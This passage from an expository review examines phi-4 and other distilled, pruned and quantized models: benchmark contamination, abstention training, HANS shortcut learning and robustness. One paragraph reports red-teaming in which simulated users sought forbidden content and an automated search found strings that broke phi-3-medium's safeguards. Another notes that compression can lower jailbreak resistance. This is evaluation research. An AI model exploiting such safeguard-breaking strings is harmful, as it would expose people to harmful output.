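| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

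Phi-4's scores reflect its training data more closely than its size. Its synthetic text concentrated on questions, answers and reasoning, and it did best on science and mathematics. Size doesn't explain its low IFEval score, because Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same size, scored almost 16 points higher. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, attribute it to the focus of their synthetic data and expect that text aimed at following instructions would largely correct it.

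The gap on DROP, by contrast, came from post-training rather than a limit on the model's reading ability. After fine-tuning, Microsoft's researchers put phi-4 through two rounds of preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one. Phi-4 scored 82.8 on DROP after fine-tuning and 86.1 after the first round, well above GPT-4o, but fell to 75.5 in the second round, in which GPT-4o had judged which responses were better. That round also raised phi-4 from 66.5 to 75.4 on ArenaHard, a chat test judged by a GPT-4 model. Abdin and colleagues think the DROP scoring is misleading here, although they don't explain how. Perhaps phi-4 learned to write longer answers that the strict scoring handled badly, much as Natural Questions may have penalised the chatty imitation models.

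Phi-4's 5.5-point lead on GPQA may be partly due to chance, since the version Microsoft used has 198 questions and the lead amounts to about 11 of them. GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher, did clearly better in two other comparisons. Microsoft's team had written an unpublished test, PhiBench, with original questions in coding, mathematics and other skills. GPT-4o scored 72.4 on it and phi-4 scored 56.2, even though the team had used PhiBench to guide phi-4's development. On a set of tasks with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o led in all six categories. The widest gap was in ranking documents by relevance, where GPT-4o scored 73.8 and phi-4 scored 54.4.

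### Obscure facts and declined questions

SimpleQA shows the largest gap in the table, but its score depends on both a model's factual knowledge and how often it guesses. Abdin and colleagues trained phi-4 to guess less. Before that training, phi-4 "would almost never admit to ignorance", and would invent a name if asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player in the world.

The researchers began with trivia questions and ran phi-4 several times on each to estimate how often it was right. They fine-tuned it on the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and on a refusal written by GPT-4o for questions it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o turn real questions into plausible but impossible ones, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an unknown name in a question about crossing the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline those too. In preference training, they ranked a correct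 answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer.

This method avoids the danger Gudibande and colleagues had raised, that imitation teaches a student to state facts it doesn't know. The decision to answer or decline depends on the student's own success rate, which makes it a crude form of calibration. But Abdin and colleagues warn that phi-4 may still invent a biography when asked about someone with a plausible name.

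The phi-4 report charts a growing share of declined SimpleQA questions over the course of post-training, but its text gives no rate. (It does mention a model that declines 94% of questions, but only as a hypothetical example.) The scoring formula still limits how much those refusals can explain. SimpleQA's score is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, c, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which is c divided by the share attempted, a. This simplifies to

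$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

A score of 3.0 means that phi-4 got 3% of the questions right if it attempted all of them, or about 1.5% if it attempted only the ones it got right. GPT-4o's score of 39.4 means that it got between about 24.5% and 39.4% right. GPT-4o therefore answered at least eight times as many questions correctly, whatever the refusal rates were.

If phi-4 had guessed on the SimpleQA questions it declined to answer, it would have got some of them right. Abdin and colleagues say that small models such as phi-4 can answer only 5–10% of SimpleQA's questions, and that before post-training phi-4 scored above Qwen2.5-14B's 5.4. If phi-4 had always guessed, it might therefore have scored between 5 and 10. Trained abstention would then account for 2 to 7 points of a 36-point gap, and missing knowledge for most of the rest.

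The formula also shows why Abdin and colleagues defend the lower score. A model that always guesses and is right 6% of the time scores 6.0. If it learns to decline most questions and gets 3% right and 3% wrong, its score drops to 5.7. Most users would still prefer the second version, because it gives 3 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 94.

### A model trained only on synthetic text

While developing phi-4, Abdin and colleagues tested whether they could leave web pages out of the training data. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source, and a second model on equal amounts of synthetic text and rewritten web pages. They compared both with phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model whose training data included both web pages and synthetic text.

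| Test | Synthetic text only | Synthetic text and rewritten web pages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

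The figures are points above or below phi-3-medium's scores. The model trained only on synthetic text equalled or beat phi-3-medium on seven tests but scored far lower on the one that depends most on remembering facts. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained this way made up more facts. A textbook written to teach reasoning is unlikely to mention details such as who won a particular by-election. Rewritten web pages retain some of those details, and using them halved the gap on that test.

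The gains are harder to attribute. They may come as much from better synthetic text, which included sources phi-3 never had, as from the removal of web pages. A second set of experiments gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, varying only the proportions of synthetic text, rewritten pages and web pages within three quarters of the data. Compared with the final mixture, TriviaQA scores were 6.9 points higher when that share combined synthetic text and web pages, and 3.0 points lower when it was all synthetic. All these models were the same size, so a small model's weakness on facts comes partly from its training text, in addition to any limit on how many facts its parameters can store.

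Abdin and colleagues kept filtered web pages in phi-4, accepting a slightly lower average score in these trials in return for better factual knowledge. After pretraining, phi-4 scored within a point of phi-3-medium on TriviaQA. But phi-3-medium later scored 7.6 on SimpleQA and phi-4 only 3.0, which is further evidence that training phi-4 to decline questions lowered its SimpleQA score.

### Practice on similar problems

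Phi models' high scores on some tests could be inflated, because a larger model that writes thousands of training exercises may reproduce test questions from its own training data or write close variants of them. The usual check removes training text that shares a long run of words with a test question. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues looked for shared runs of 13 words and for many shared runs of 7. As an example of what such a check can catch, they cite a problem from a public training set about replacing an oarsman who weighs 53 kg, which is almost identical to one in a published test. They acknowledge that a rephrased question can still get through.

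This check missed many close matches between phi-1's exercises and HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues found four HumanEval tasks that shared 13 words with an exercise, and all four were false positives. When they compared the meaning and structure of the code instead, 71 of the 164 tasks had a close match among the exercises. Phi-1 outperformed StarCoder, a model 12 times its size, only on those 71 tasks, solving 82% of them to StarCoder's 58%. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 29%.

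When Gunasekar and colleagues removed the training exercises that matched HumanEval problems and retrained phi-1, its score stayed at 50.6%. Removing 40% of all the exercises, including many that were only vaguely similar, lowered it to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. Phi-1 had learned a skill that transferred to new tasks rather than just copying answers, but it had been trained on the kind of task that HumanEval contains.

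A separate team, which had no access to the exercises, also wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, whereas on HumanEval phi-1 had led by 17 points when StarCoder was given no special prompting. The 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 had beaten StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval but lost to it by 6 on the new problems. These results don't support Gunasekar and colleagues' conclusion that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder and that the models ranked as they had on HumanEval. Phi-1 still did remarkably well for its size, but its lead over StarCoder was much smaller than the HumanEval scores had suggested.

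### GSM1k

Scale AI ran a larger check of this kind on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people about $180,000 to write and check a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Its 1,205 problems are new rather than reworded, and the researchers kept them private to keep them out of training data.

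Such a comparison is only useful if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

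Zhang and colleagues ran each model with two prompts. The standard prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training problems, and the alternative used eight examples from elsewhere.

| Model | GSM8K, standard | GSM1k, standard | GSM8K, alternative | GSM1k, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 32.1 | 27.1 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
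| Phi-3-medium | 87.4 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

With the standard prompt, phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on new problems than on GSM8K, while Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size, dropped by less than one point. Phi-2 was slightly ahead of Llama-2-70B on GSM8K but 4 points behind on the new problems, or nearly 7 with the alternative prompt, so there was a real but modest difference between the models despite their similar GSM8K scores.

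Phi-2's drop is a sign of overfitting, which means that a model does better on a particular test than on other questions of the same kind and difficulty. The drop doesn't show that phi-2 was unable to reason. A model that had only memorised GSM8K's answers would have scored close to zero on GSM1k, because none of those answers would fit, whereas phi-2 worked out the answers to half of the new problems. The fair reading is that phi-2 could solve about 50% of school arithmetic problems like these, and that its GSM8K score overstated this ability by about 6 points.

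The size of the drop is uncertain. Chance alone could change phi-2's drop by about 4 points in either direction, and the drop was only 3.4 points with the alternative prompt. A version of Phi-3-medium that accepts longer inputs lost 4.4 points with the standard prompt but gained half a point with the alternative. The pattern across the family is more convincing than any single figure, because all six Phi models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on the new problems with the standard prompt, and five of the six did worse with the alternative.

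Models not known for synthetic data also had drops. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost as much as phi-2 with the standard prompt, and Yi-6B-Chat, a small model from another Chinese company, had the largest drop, 8 points. The strongest large models lost almost nothing, but that doesn't prove their training data was clean. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company filtered the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a model good enough to solve the new problems shows no drop, even if it has seen the old ones.

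To examine how far contamination explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's drop with the probability it assigned to GSM8K's questions, since a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. The correlation was 0.36, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. However, the public training data for Llemma, a family of mathematics models, contained a few GSM8K problems, yet these models hardly overfitted. Another mathematics model had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. Developers can also cause overfitting by collecting training problems that resemble a benchmark, or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Phi-1's exercises make the first of these plausible for the Phi family, but nobody has isolated the cause of phi-2's drop.

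### The November 2024 AMC contests

Phi-4 did better on new problems from the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school mathematics contests with 25 multiple-choice questions per test. The tests appeared after Microsoft had collected all of phi-4's training data and after every comparison model had been released. Abdin and colleagues ran each model several times on four tests, which had 78 different questions between them. A correct answer earned 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150.

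The three final candidates for phi-4 all averaged more than 89 points, or about 15 correct answers out of 25. The model that Microsoft released outscored other models of its size and much larger leading models. The reasoning model QwQ scored far higher, at 124.5, but it had more than twice as many parameters and used four times as many tokens.

Phi-4 can't have memorised the AMC questions because they did not yet exist when it was trained, so its AMC result makes contamination an unlikely explanation for its lead on MATH. Microsoft's researchers also chose their training settings before they looked at these scores. They had seen the scores of two candidates when they made the final choice, but say they based it on other grounds.

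The new contests used a familiar kind of problem. Many MATH problems come from earlier AMC tests and similar contests, and phi-4's training data included tens of millions of questions and solutions from public and purchased collections. A good score on the next year's test is therefore evidence of skill at contest mathematics but weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Abdin and colleagues mention, for example, that phi-4 may say 9.9 is smaller than 9.11. They also report no phi-4 scores on older AMC tests, so readers cannot calculate a drop like the one Zhang and colleagues measured for phi-2.

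### Faulty and hostile prompts

Neither fresh test altered questions to make a model fail. The clearest statement about robustness to such changes comes from Gunasekar and colleagues, who report that phi-1's performance "substantially degrades" when a prompt contains grammatical mistakes. They attribute this to the uniform language and style of the training data. Their explanation is consistent with the data's inclusion of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, which contain few of the errors that people make. But they illustrate the weakness with examples instead of measuring it, and they did not give the same faulty prompts to GPT-3.5.

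Microsoft tested phi-4's resistance to harmful requests in simulated conversations where GPT-4o played a user seeking forbidden content. Phi-4's responses were harmful to some degree 7.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the 14-billion-parameter phi-3. A Microsoft team also used an automatic search to find strings of text that broke phi-3-medium's safeguards, and those strings did not work on phi-4. This second test is limited because an attacker with access to phi-4 would search for strings that work on phi-4 itself. Microsoft published no GPT-4o scores for either test, so the results don't show whether phi-4 resists attacks as well as GPT-4o, its teacher.

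### Whether phi-4 goes beyond distillation

Abdin and colleagues base their claim that phi-4 goes "beyond distillation" on its higher scores than its teacher, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics. The AMC result supports the claim for mathematics. According to the training records, phi-4 was already ahead on MATH after fine-tuning, with 77.1 to GPT-4o's 74.6. It trailed on GPQA at that stage, with 47.3 to 50.6, and took the lead only during preference training.

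The first round of that training used phi-4's own success rates, which GPT-4o's text did not supply. The researchers took a problem with a known answer, stopped a solution at various points and had phi-4 finish it many times from each point. The share of correct endings gave the chance of success. Sometimes one token changed that chance sharply, for example by starting a method on which the model often made mistakes. The researchers then trained phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success over tokens that lowered it. This procedure, which they call pivotal token search, raised the model's GPQA score by 6.3 points and its MATH score by 3.4.

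However, a student can also pass its teacher by learning from filtered versions of the teacher's text. Suppose a teacher solves a problem correctly in 60% of many attempts and its wrong answers are all different. The most common answer will almost always be right, so a student trained on such answers could become more reliable than a single attempt by the teacher. Abdin and colleagues compared phi-4 with GPT-4o's ordinary answers, but a comparison with GPT-4o's majority answers would be fairer because Microsoft used majority votes in building phi-4's data.

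The claim is reasonable if distillation means copying a teacher's first attempts. Filtering, answer checks and questions written by people all added to what phi-4 learned from GPT-4o, although no experiment separates their effects, and Microsoft did not train a similar model without GPT-4o's help. The claim applies to a narrow range of skills, since GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 tests, including the unpublished one that Microsoft's own team wrote.

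## Controlled experiments with compressed models and synthetic data

Some researchers have run small experiments to separate the effects of distillation, size and training data. Each experiment starts from one model and changes only one or two things. The earliest used classifiers, which choose a label for a text rather than generate text.

### Natural language inference and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that a model can get this example right without using the grammar. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and a model may answer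 "entailment" whenever that happens. It would then give the same answer for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail that the actor paid the judge.

This word-overlap shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in which the shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. They therefore built HANS, 30,000 pairs generated from templates, in which the hypothesis always uses words from the premise but follows from it only half the time, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" followed by "The actor danced") or a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The artist slept").

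McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including Google's widely used BERT. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test but answered "entailment" to most of HANS, and it got every pair that only swapped subject and object wrong. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS. They did about equally well on pairs with and without entailment, so their errors aren't explained by the shortcut of assuming entailment when two sentences share words.

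BERT scored very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data. The model was therefore capable of avoiding the shortcut, and had learned it largely because the original training set contained few examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

### Distilled and pruned versions of BERT

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021, presented at a conference in 2023), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues examined whether smaller versions of BERT rely on such shortcuts more than BERT itself does. They started with BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 109 million parameters, and two models that other teams had distilled from it, DistilBERT and MiniLM, which have 66 million parameters each.

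They also made smaller versions by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model. In one method, they set the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero during fine-tuning, until they had removed between 20% and 70% of the parameters. In another, they removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned every version in the same way on three tasks and averaged three runs. They paired each task's ordinary test with at least one out-of-distribution test on which common shortcuts fail. For MNLI, they used HANS. For FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, they used two "symmetric" tests designed to make the claim's wording useless as a clue. For QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, they used PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

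| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | HANS | Symmetric FEVER, v1 / v2 | PAWS, Wikipedia / QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 / 64.5 | 48.9 / 34.7 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 89.9 | 51.2 | 51.9 / 60.4 | 48.1 / 34.6 |
| MiniLM | 66 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 / 60.7 | 46.8 / 31.0 |
| BERT's first six layers | 66 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 51.6 | 52.6 / 60.4 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
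| Six layers, pretrained without a teacher | 66 | 81.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 / 62.6 | 46.4 / 33.9 |
| BERT, 40% pruned | 65 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 54.7 | 57.2 / 64.0 | 46.6 / 32.4 |
| BERT, 70% pruned | 33 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 52.2 | 56.6 / 63.3 | 45.4 / 30.7 |

DistilBERT scored within 2 points of its teacher on MNLI but 8.6 points below it on HANS, where it did little better than always giving the same answer. Pruning 40% of BERT's parameters lowered its score by 0.2 points on MNLI and 5.1 on HANS. In both cases, the MNLI result gave almost no indication of the larger drop on HANS. BERT-base was itself weak on the harder tests, so these small models were losing what little resistance to shortcuts it had.

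To compare drops, Du and colleagues calculate the share of its ordinary score that a model loses on the harder test, and divide it by the share that BERT-base loses:

$$F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{small}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT-base}}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}} - \text{acc}_{\text{harder}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

BERT-base loses 29.0% of its score from MNLI to HANS, and the 40% pruned model loses 34.9%, which gives the pruned model a relative bias of 1.20. DistilBERT and MiniLM each have a relative bias of about 1.3 on this comparison and 1.16 on average over the three tasks.

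Relative bias becomes misleading when a model's HANS score is close to about 50%, the score of a model that ignores grammar. Once a model reaches that level, losing more ordinary accuracy makes its relative bias look better. BERT with 70% of its parameters pruned did worse than the 60% version on both MNLI (81.8 against 83.4) and HANS (52.2 against 52.8), but its relative bias was slightly lower (1.25 against 1.27).

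### Whether distillation or size caused the drop

Two of the six-layer models in the table had no teacher and serve as controls that most comparisons of released models lack. One is BERT with its upper half removed, and the other was pretrained in the ordinary way at the smaller size. They scored 51.6 and 52.2 on HANS, within a point of the distilled models, so most of the drop from BERT-base occurs without distillation.

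Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compression plays a significant role of its own, because the distilled models had a slightly higher average relative bias (1.16 against 1.13 and 1.155). The gap is too small to support that conclusion. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the basic overlap shortcut fails, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

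Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone shifts the overall score by about 2 points from run to run, and by a little over 1 point in an average of three runs. BERT-base's 8-point lead over the distilled models is much larger than that, but the differences between the distilled models and their controls are not. The same is true of the differences between the three models that Du and colleagues use to argue that size can't be the whole explanation. Those models had the same number of heads removed, and their HANS scores ranged only from 53.7 to 55.5.

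The results on the other tasks are also inconclusive. On FEVER, the six-layer model pretrained without a teacher beat both distilled models by 1 to 3 points on the ordinary test and both symmetric tests. On PAWS, DistilBERT had the best scores of the four 66-million-parameter models and nearly matched BERT-base.

In the same study, Du and colleagues came closer to isolating the teacher's effect by fine-tuning MiniLM twice, once on the correct labels alone and once with most of the weight on the probabilities of a BERT-base model fine-tuned for the same task. Both versions scored 83.1 on MNLI, but the one with a teacher scored higher on HANS (53.7 against 51.4). They repeated the comparison with the 40% pruned BERT. Across both models, using the teacher's probabilities raised nine of ten out-of-distribution scores, mostly by a point or two. Distillation during fine-tuning made the small models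 slightly more robust, even though the teacher relied heavily on shortcuts.

Parameter count doesn't explain everything, because the 40% pruned BERT has about as many parameters as the distilled models but did better on HANS and FEVER. It kept all 12 layers, whereas the six-layer controls lost half, so depth may also matter.

An experiment outside language also suggests that model size affects robustness. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes models that classify internet traffic. The researchers planted a feature that agreed with the right label 90% of the time in training, then set it to a wrong value in testing. The small models lost about 0.19 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, whether they had learned from a teacher or directly from labels. The teacher, about 23 times larger, lost 0.10.

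### Easy and hard examples

Du and colleagues attribute the weakness of compressed models to shortcuts learned from easy examples. They used an existing split of MNLI's ordinary test into 5,488 easy and 4,302 hard examples. An example counted as easy if a model that saw only the hypothesis could guess the label, which meant that something in the wording revealed the answer.

When Du and colleagues pruned 40% of BERT's parameters, the model scored 91.0% on easy examples and 74.9% on hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grew to 22.7 points when they pruned 85%. The distilled model, MiniLM, had a gap of 17.7 points. Du and colleagues also report that compressed models made overconfident predictions on easy examples, and they used this finding to design a more robust form of distillation.

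The growing gap fits their explanation but does not prove it. Any model that loses ability would probably lose more on hard questions than on easy ones, whether or not it relies on shortcuts. The division into easy and hard questions also concerns a different kind of clue from the one HANS tests, because a model given only the hypothesis can't detect which of its words also occur in the premise. It may instead have learned, for example, that "not" often signals a contradiction.

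*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for large language models. It attributes a student's losses on out-of-distribution data partly to accidental patterns in the distillation dataset. It also criticizes ordinary distillation for weighting all examples equally, including those on which the teacher relied on a shortcut.

### Synthetic data and the overlap shortcut

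A shortcut could also pass from one model to another through synthetic text. A model that has learned to associate overlapping words with entailment may write training examples in which that association is even stronger. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected a model trained on such examples to improve on MNLI but get worse on HANS.

The researchers used Meta's Llama-2-7B with an added classifier. They prepared six starting models, one without fine-tuning and five fine-tuned on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 sentence pairs from MNLI. They also trained a second copy of Llama-2-7B to write pairs for a given label, and it generated about 1.8 million. They then trained each starting model further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, taken either from this synthetic data or from MNLI, with equal numbers of each label.

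The expected pattern appeared clearly only from the 20,000-pair starting point. From the largest starting point, HANS scores fell by a fair amount, but not steadily as the synthetic data increased. In models that had seen little or no MNLI data, synthetic pairs raised the MNLI score, and with enough of them the gain was about as large as from original pairs. However, original pairs usually raised the HANS score more, or lowered it less, than synthetic pairs did.

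The generator's text helps explain why the damage was limited. The hypothesis used only words from the premise in 3.9% of the synthetic entailment pairs, compared with 1.6% in MNLI, but this overlap was also more common in synthetic pairs with the other two labels. Overlap was therefore hardly a better clue to the answer in the synthetic data than in MNLI. If the three labels are equally frequent, entailment is the right answer for about 91% of overlapping pairs in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI.

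Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set from the same synthetic collection, in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Models trained on it did worst on almost every test, and their accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads fell towards zero. This control shows that synthetic data can strengthen a model's reliance on overlap and that HANS would detect it. The ordinary synthetic set was evidently far less biased, although variation between runs, like that in the BERT experiments, could still hide a smaller effect. Zhang and Pavlick do not mention repeating their runs.

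Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the result about distillation. The generator was the same size as the model trained on its output, so the experiment tests the effect of model-written text without a stronger teacher. Zhang and Pavlick also kept every synthetic pair from which they could extract both sentences, without checking the labels. Any mislabeled pairs could explain part of the original data's advantage on HANS.

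### Pruning and quantization in models that write text

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. With a step of 0.1, for example, it would round 0.437 to 0.4. Models commonly use 16 bits per parameter, and reducing that to 4 bits cuts parameter memory by about three quarters without removing any parameters.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pruning and quantization in models that follow instructions and write text. It uses TrustLLM, a collection of tests, to score ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The robustness score averages results from tests with altered wording, including AdvGLUE, and tests with out-of-distribution inputs. The pruning column in the table gives the range over six pruned versions. AWQ and GPTQ are two ways of choosing the rounded values in quantization.

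| Model | Original robustness | Pruned | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 47.3–61.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 53.4–61.0 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.4 | – | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.8 | – | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.4 | – | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.4 | – | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.4 | – | 53.3 | 62.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B is the only model here that was both pruned and quantized. Pruning lowered its robustness by 6 to 14 points, while quantization did not lower it. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, also found that quantization reduced the model's robustness less than pruning did, but their pruned versions kept 96–97% of the original score, compared with 80–91% for Lin and colleagues. Both teams used the same pruning methods and drew on TrustLLM, but they used different sample texts to decide which parameters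 to remove, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Quantization can reduce robustness even when overall trustworthiness falls little. Lin and colleagues report losses below 2% in overall trustworthiness for the larger models. With AWQ, Llama-3.2-3B's overall score hardly changed because it lost 7.6 points of robustness but gained 13.2 of fairness. It is also uncertain which quantization method is better. Lin and colleagues prefer GPTQ, whereas Zhou, Kurz and Zhao (2025), in *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models*, recommend AWQ after testing six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They too found quantization better than pruning, with a smaller advantage on complex knowledge and reasoning tasks.

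Lin and colleagues then ask whether a developer who needs a small model should train one from scratch or compress a larger one. They compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B with four uncompressed models of 360 to 500 million parameters. The quantized model scored 67.3 or 68.6 for robustness, depending on the method, and the others scored between 48.0 and 62.4. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which comes from the same family and scored 62.4.

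This result is useful when memory is limited, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits needs about 0.75 gigabytes, while one with 0.5 billion at 16 bits needs about 1 gigabyte. It is weaker evidence against training small models from scratch, because the quantized model still has three times as many parameters and began as a small model that Alibaba had pretrained in the ordinary way.

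### A teacher less robust than its student

For their distillation experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to match the probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers. All four of the smaller model's scores rose.

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (teacher) | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before distillation | 80.1 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 30.0 |
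| Qwen2.5-3B after distillation | 82.1 | 41.4 | 69.9 | 32.5 |

Lin and colleagues take this as a benefit of learning from a more reliable model. That is plausible for ethics and privacy, where the student moved towards a teacher that scored higher. But in robustness and fairness, the student started out ahead of the teacher and its lead grew. Something else must have raised those scores, perhaps the extra training on Alpaca or chance. The study has no control in which the student was fine-tuned on Alpaca without the teacher, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It also reports no ordinary benchmark scores, so it can't show whether the student was close to its teacher in general ability.

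### How far the classifier results carry over

Du and colleagues, Zhang and Pavlick, and Lin and colleagues all show that ordinary accuracy, or an overall average, can stay nearly level while robustness changes. None of their experiments shows that learning from another model's output by itself makes a student fragile. Cutting BERT in half lowered its HANS score about as much as distilling it, typical synthetic pairs did no consistent harm, and the distilled Qwen model became slightly more robust. There is better evidence that fragility comes from a smaller network and gaps in its training data.

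One reason classifiers such as BERT learn shortcuts is that they train on hundreds of thousands of examples of a single task. A general model has much broader training and answers inference questions from a prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 was right on every HANS pair where the basic overlap shortcut fails. BERT had averaged 28% on such pairs over its 100 runs. GPT-4 scored lower, 73.5% and 80.0%, on pairs where the two narrower versions of the shortcut fail.

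The accuracy of weaker general models depended heavily on the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model got 40.7% of the basic overlap pairs right with a plain question, 3.6% when the prompt included three solved examples, and 69.7% when it reasoned step by step. Any comparison of a student with its teacher on such a test could therefore change with the prompt.

The advantage of size seems to carry over. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested base Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did better on HANS. They found almost no HANS text in the training data of models they trained themselves, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. Neither they nor Yuan and colleagues compared a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size.

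The best evidence on distilled models that generate text comes from von Rad and colleagues. They tested two models with about 4 billion parameters that Nvidia had made by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling the original into the pruned versions. One had fewer layers, and the other had narrower layers. The model with fewer layers scored 60.9 on MMLU, close to the original's 61.4, but its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems was 30.0, compared with the original's 76.8. An arithmetic solution can fail at any step, so tests that require only a label, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, can miss this kind of damage.

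The two Nvidia models kept 84% and 79% of the original's robustness score. A third model, distilled by another team from Qwen2.5-7B, kept all of its teacher's robustness but only 72% of its safety score, which covers jailbreaks and other harmful requests. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, models that kept more of their general performance also tended to keep more of their robustness, much as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found with mild alterations. Safety showed no such relationship (rank correlation −0.04), so a compressed model's benchmark scores do little to predict how it will respond to a harmful request.

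## DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on new and altered mathematics problems

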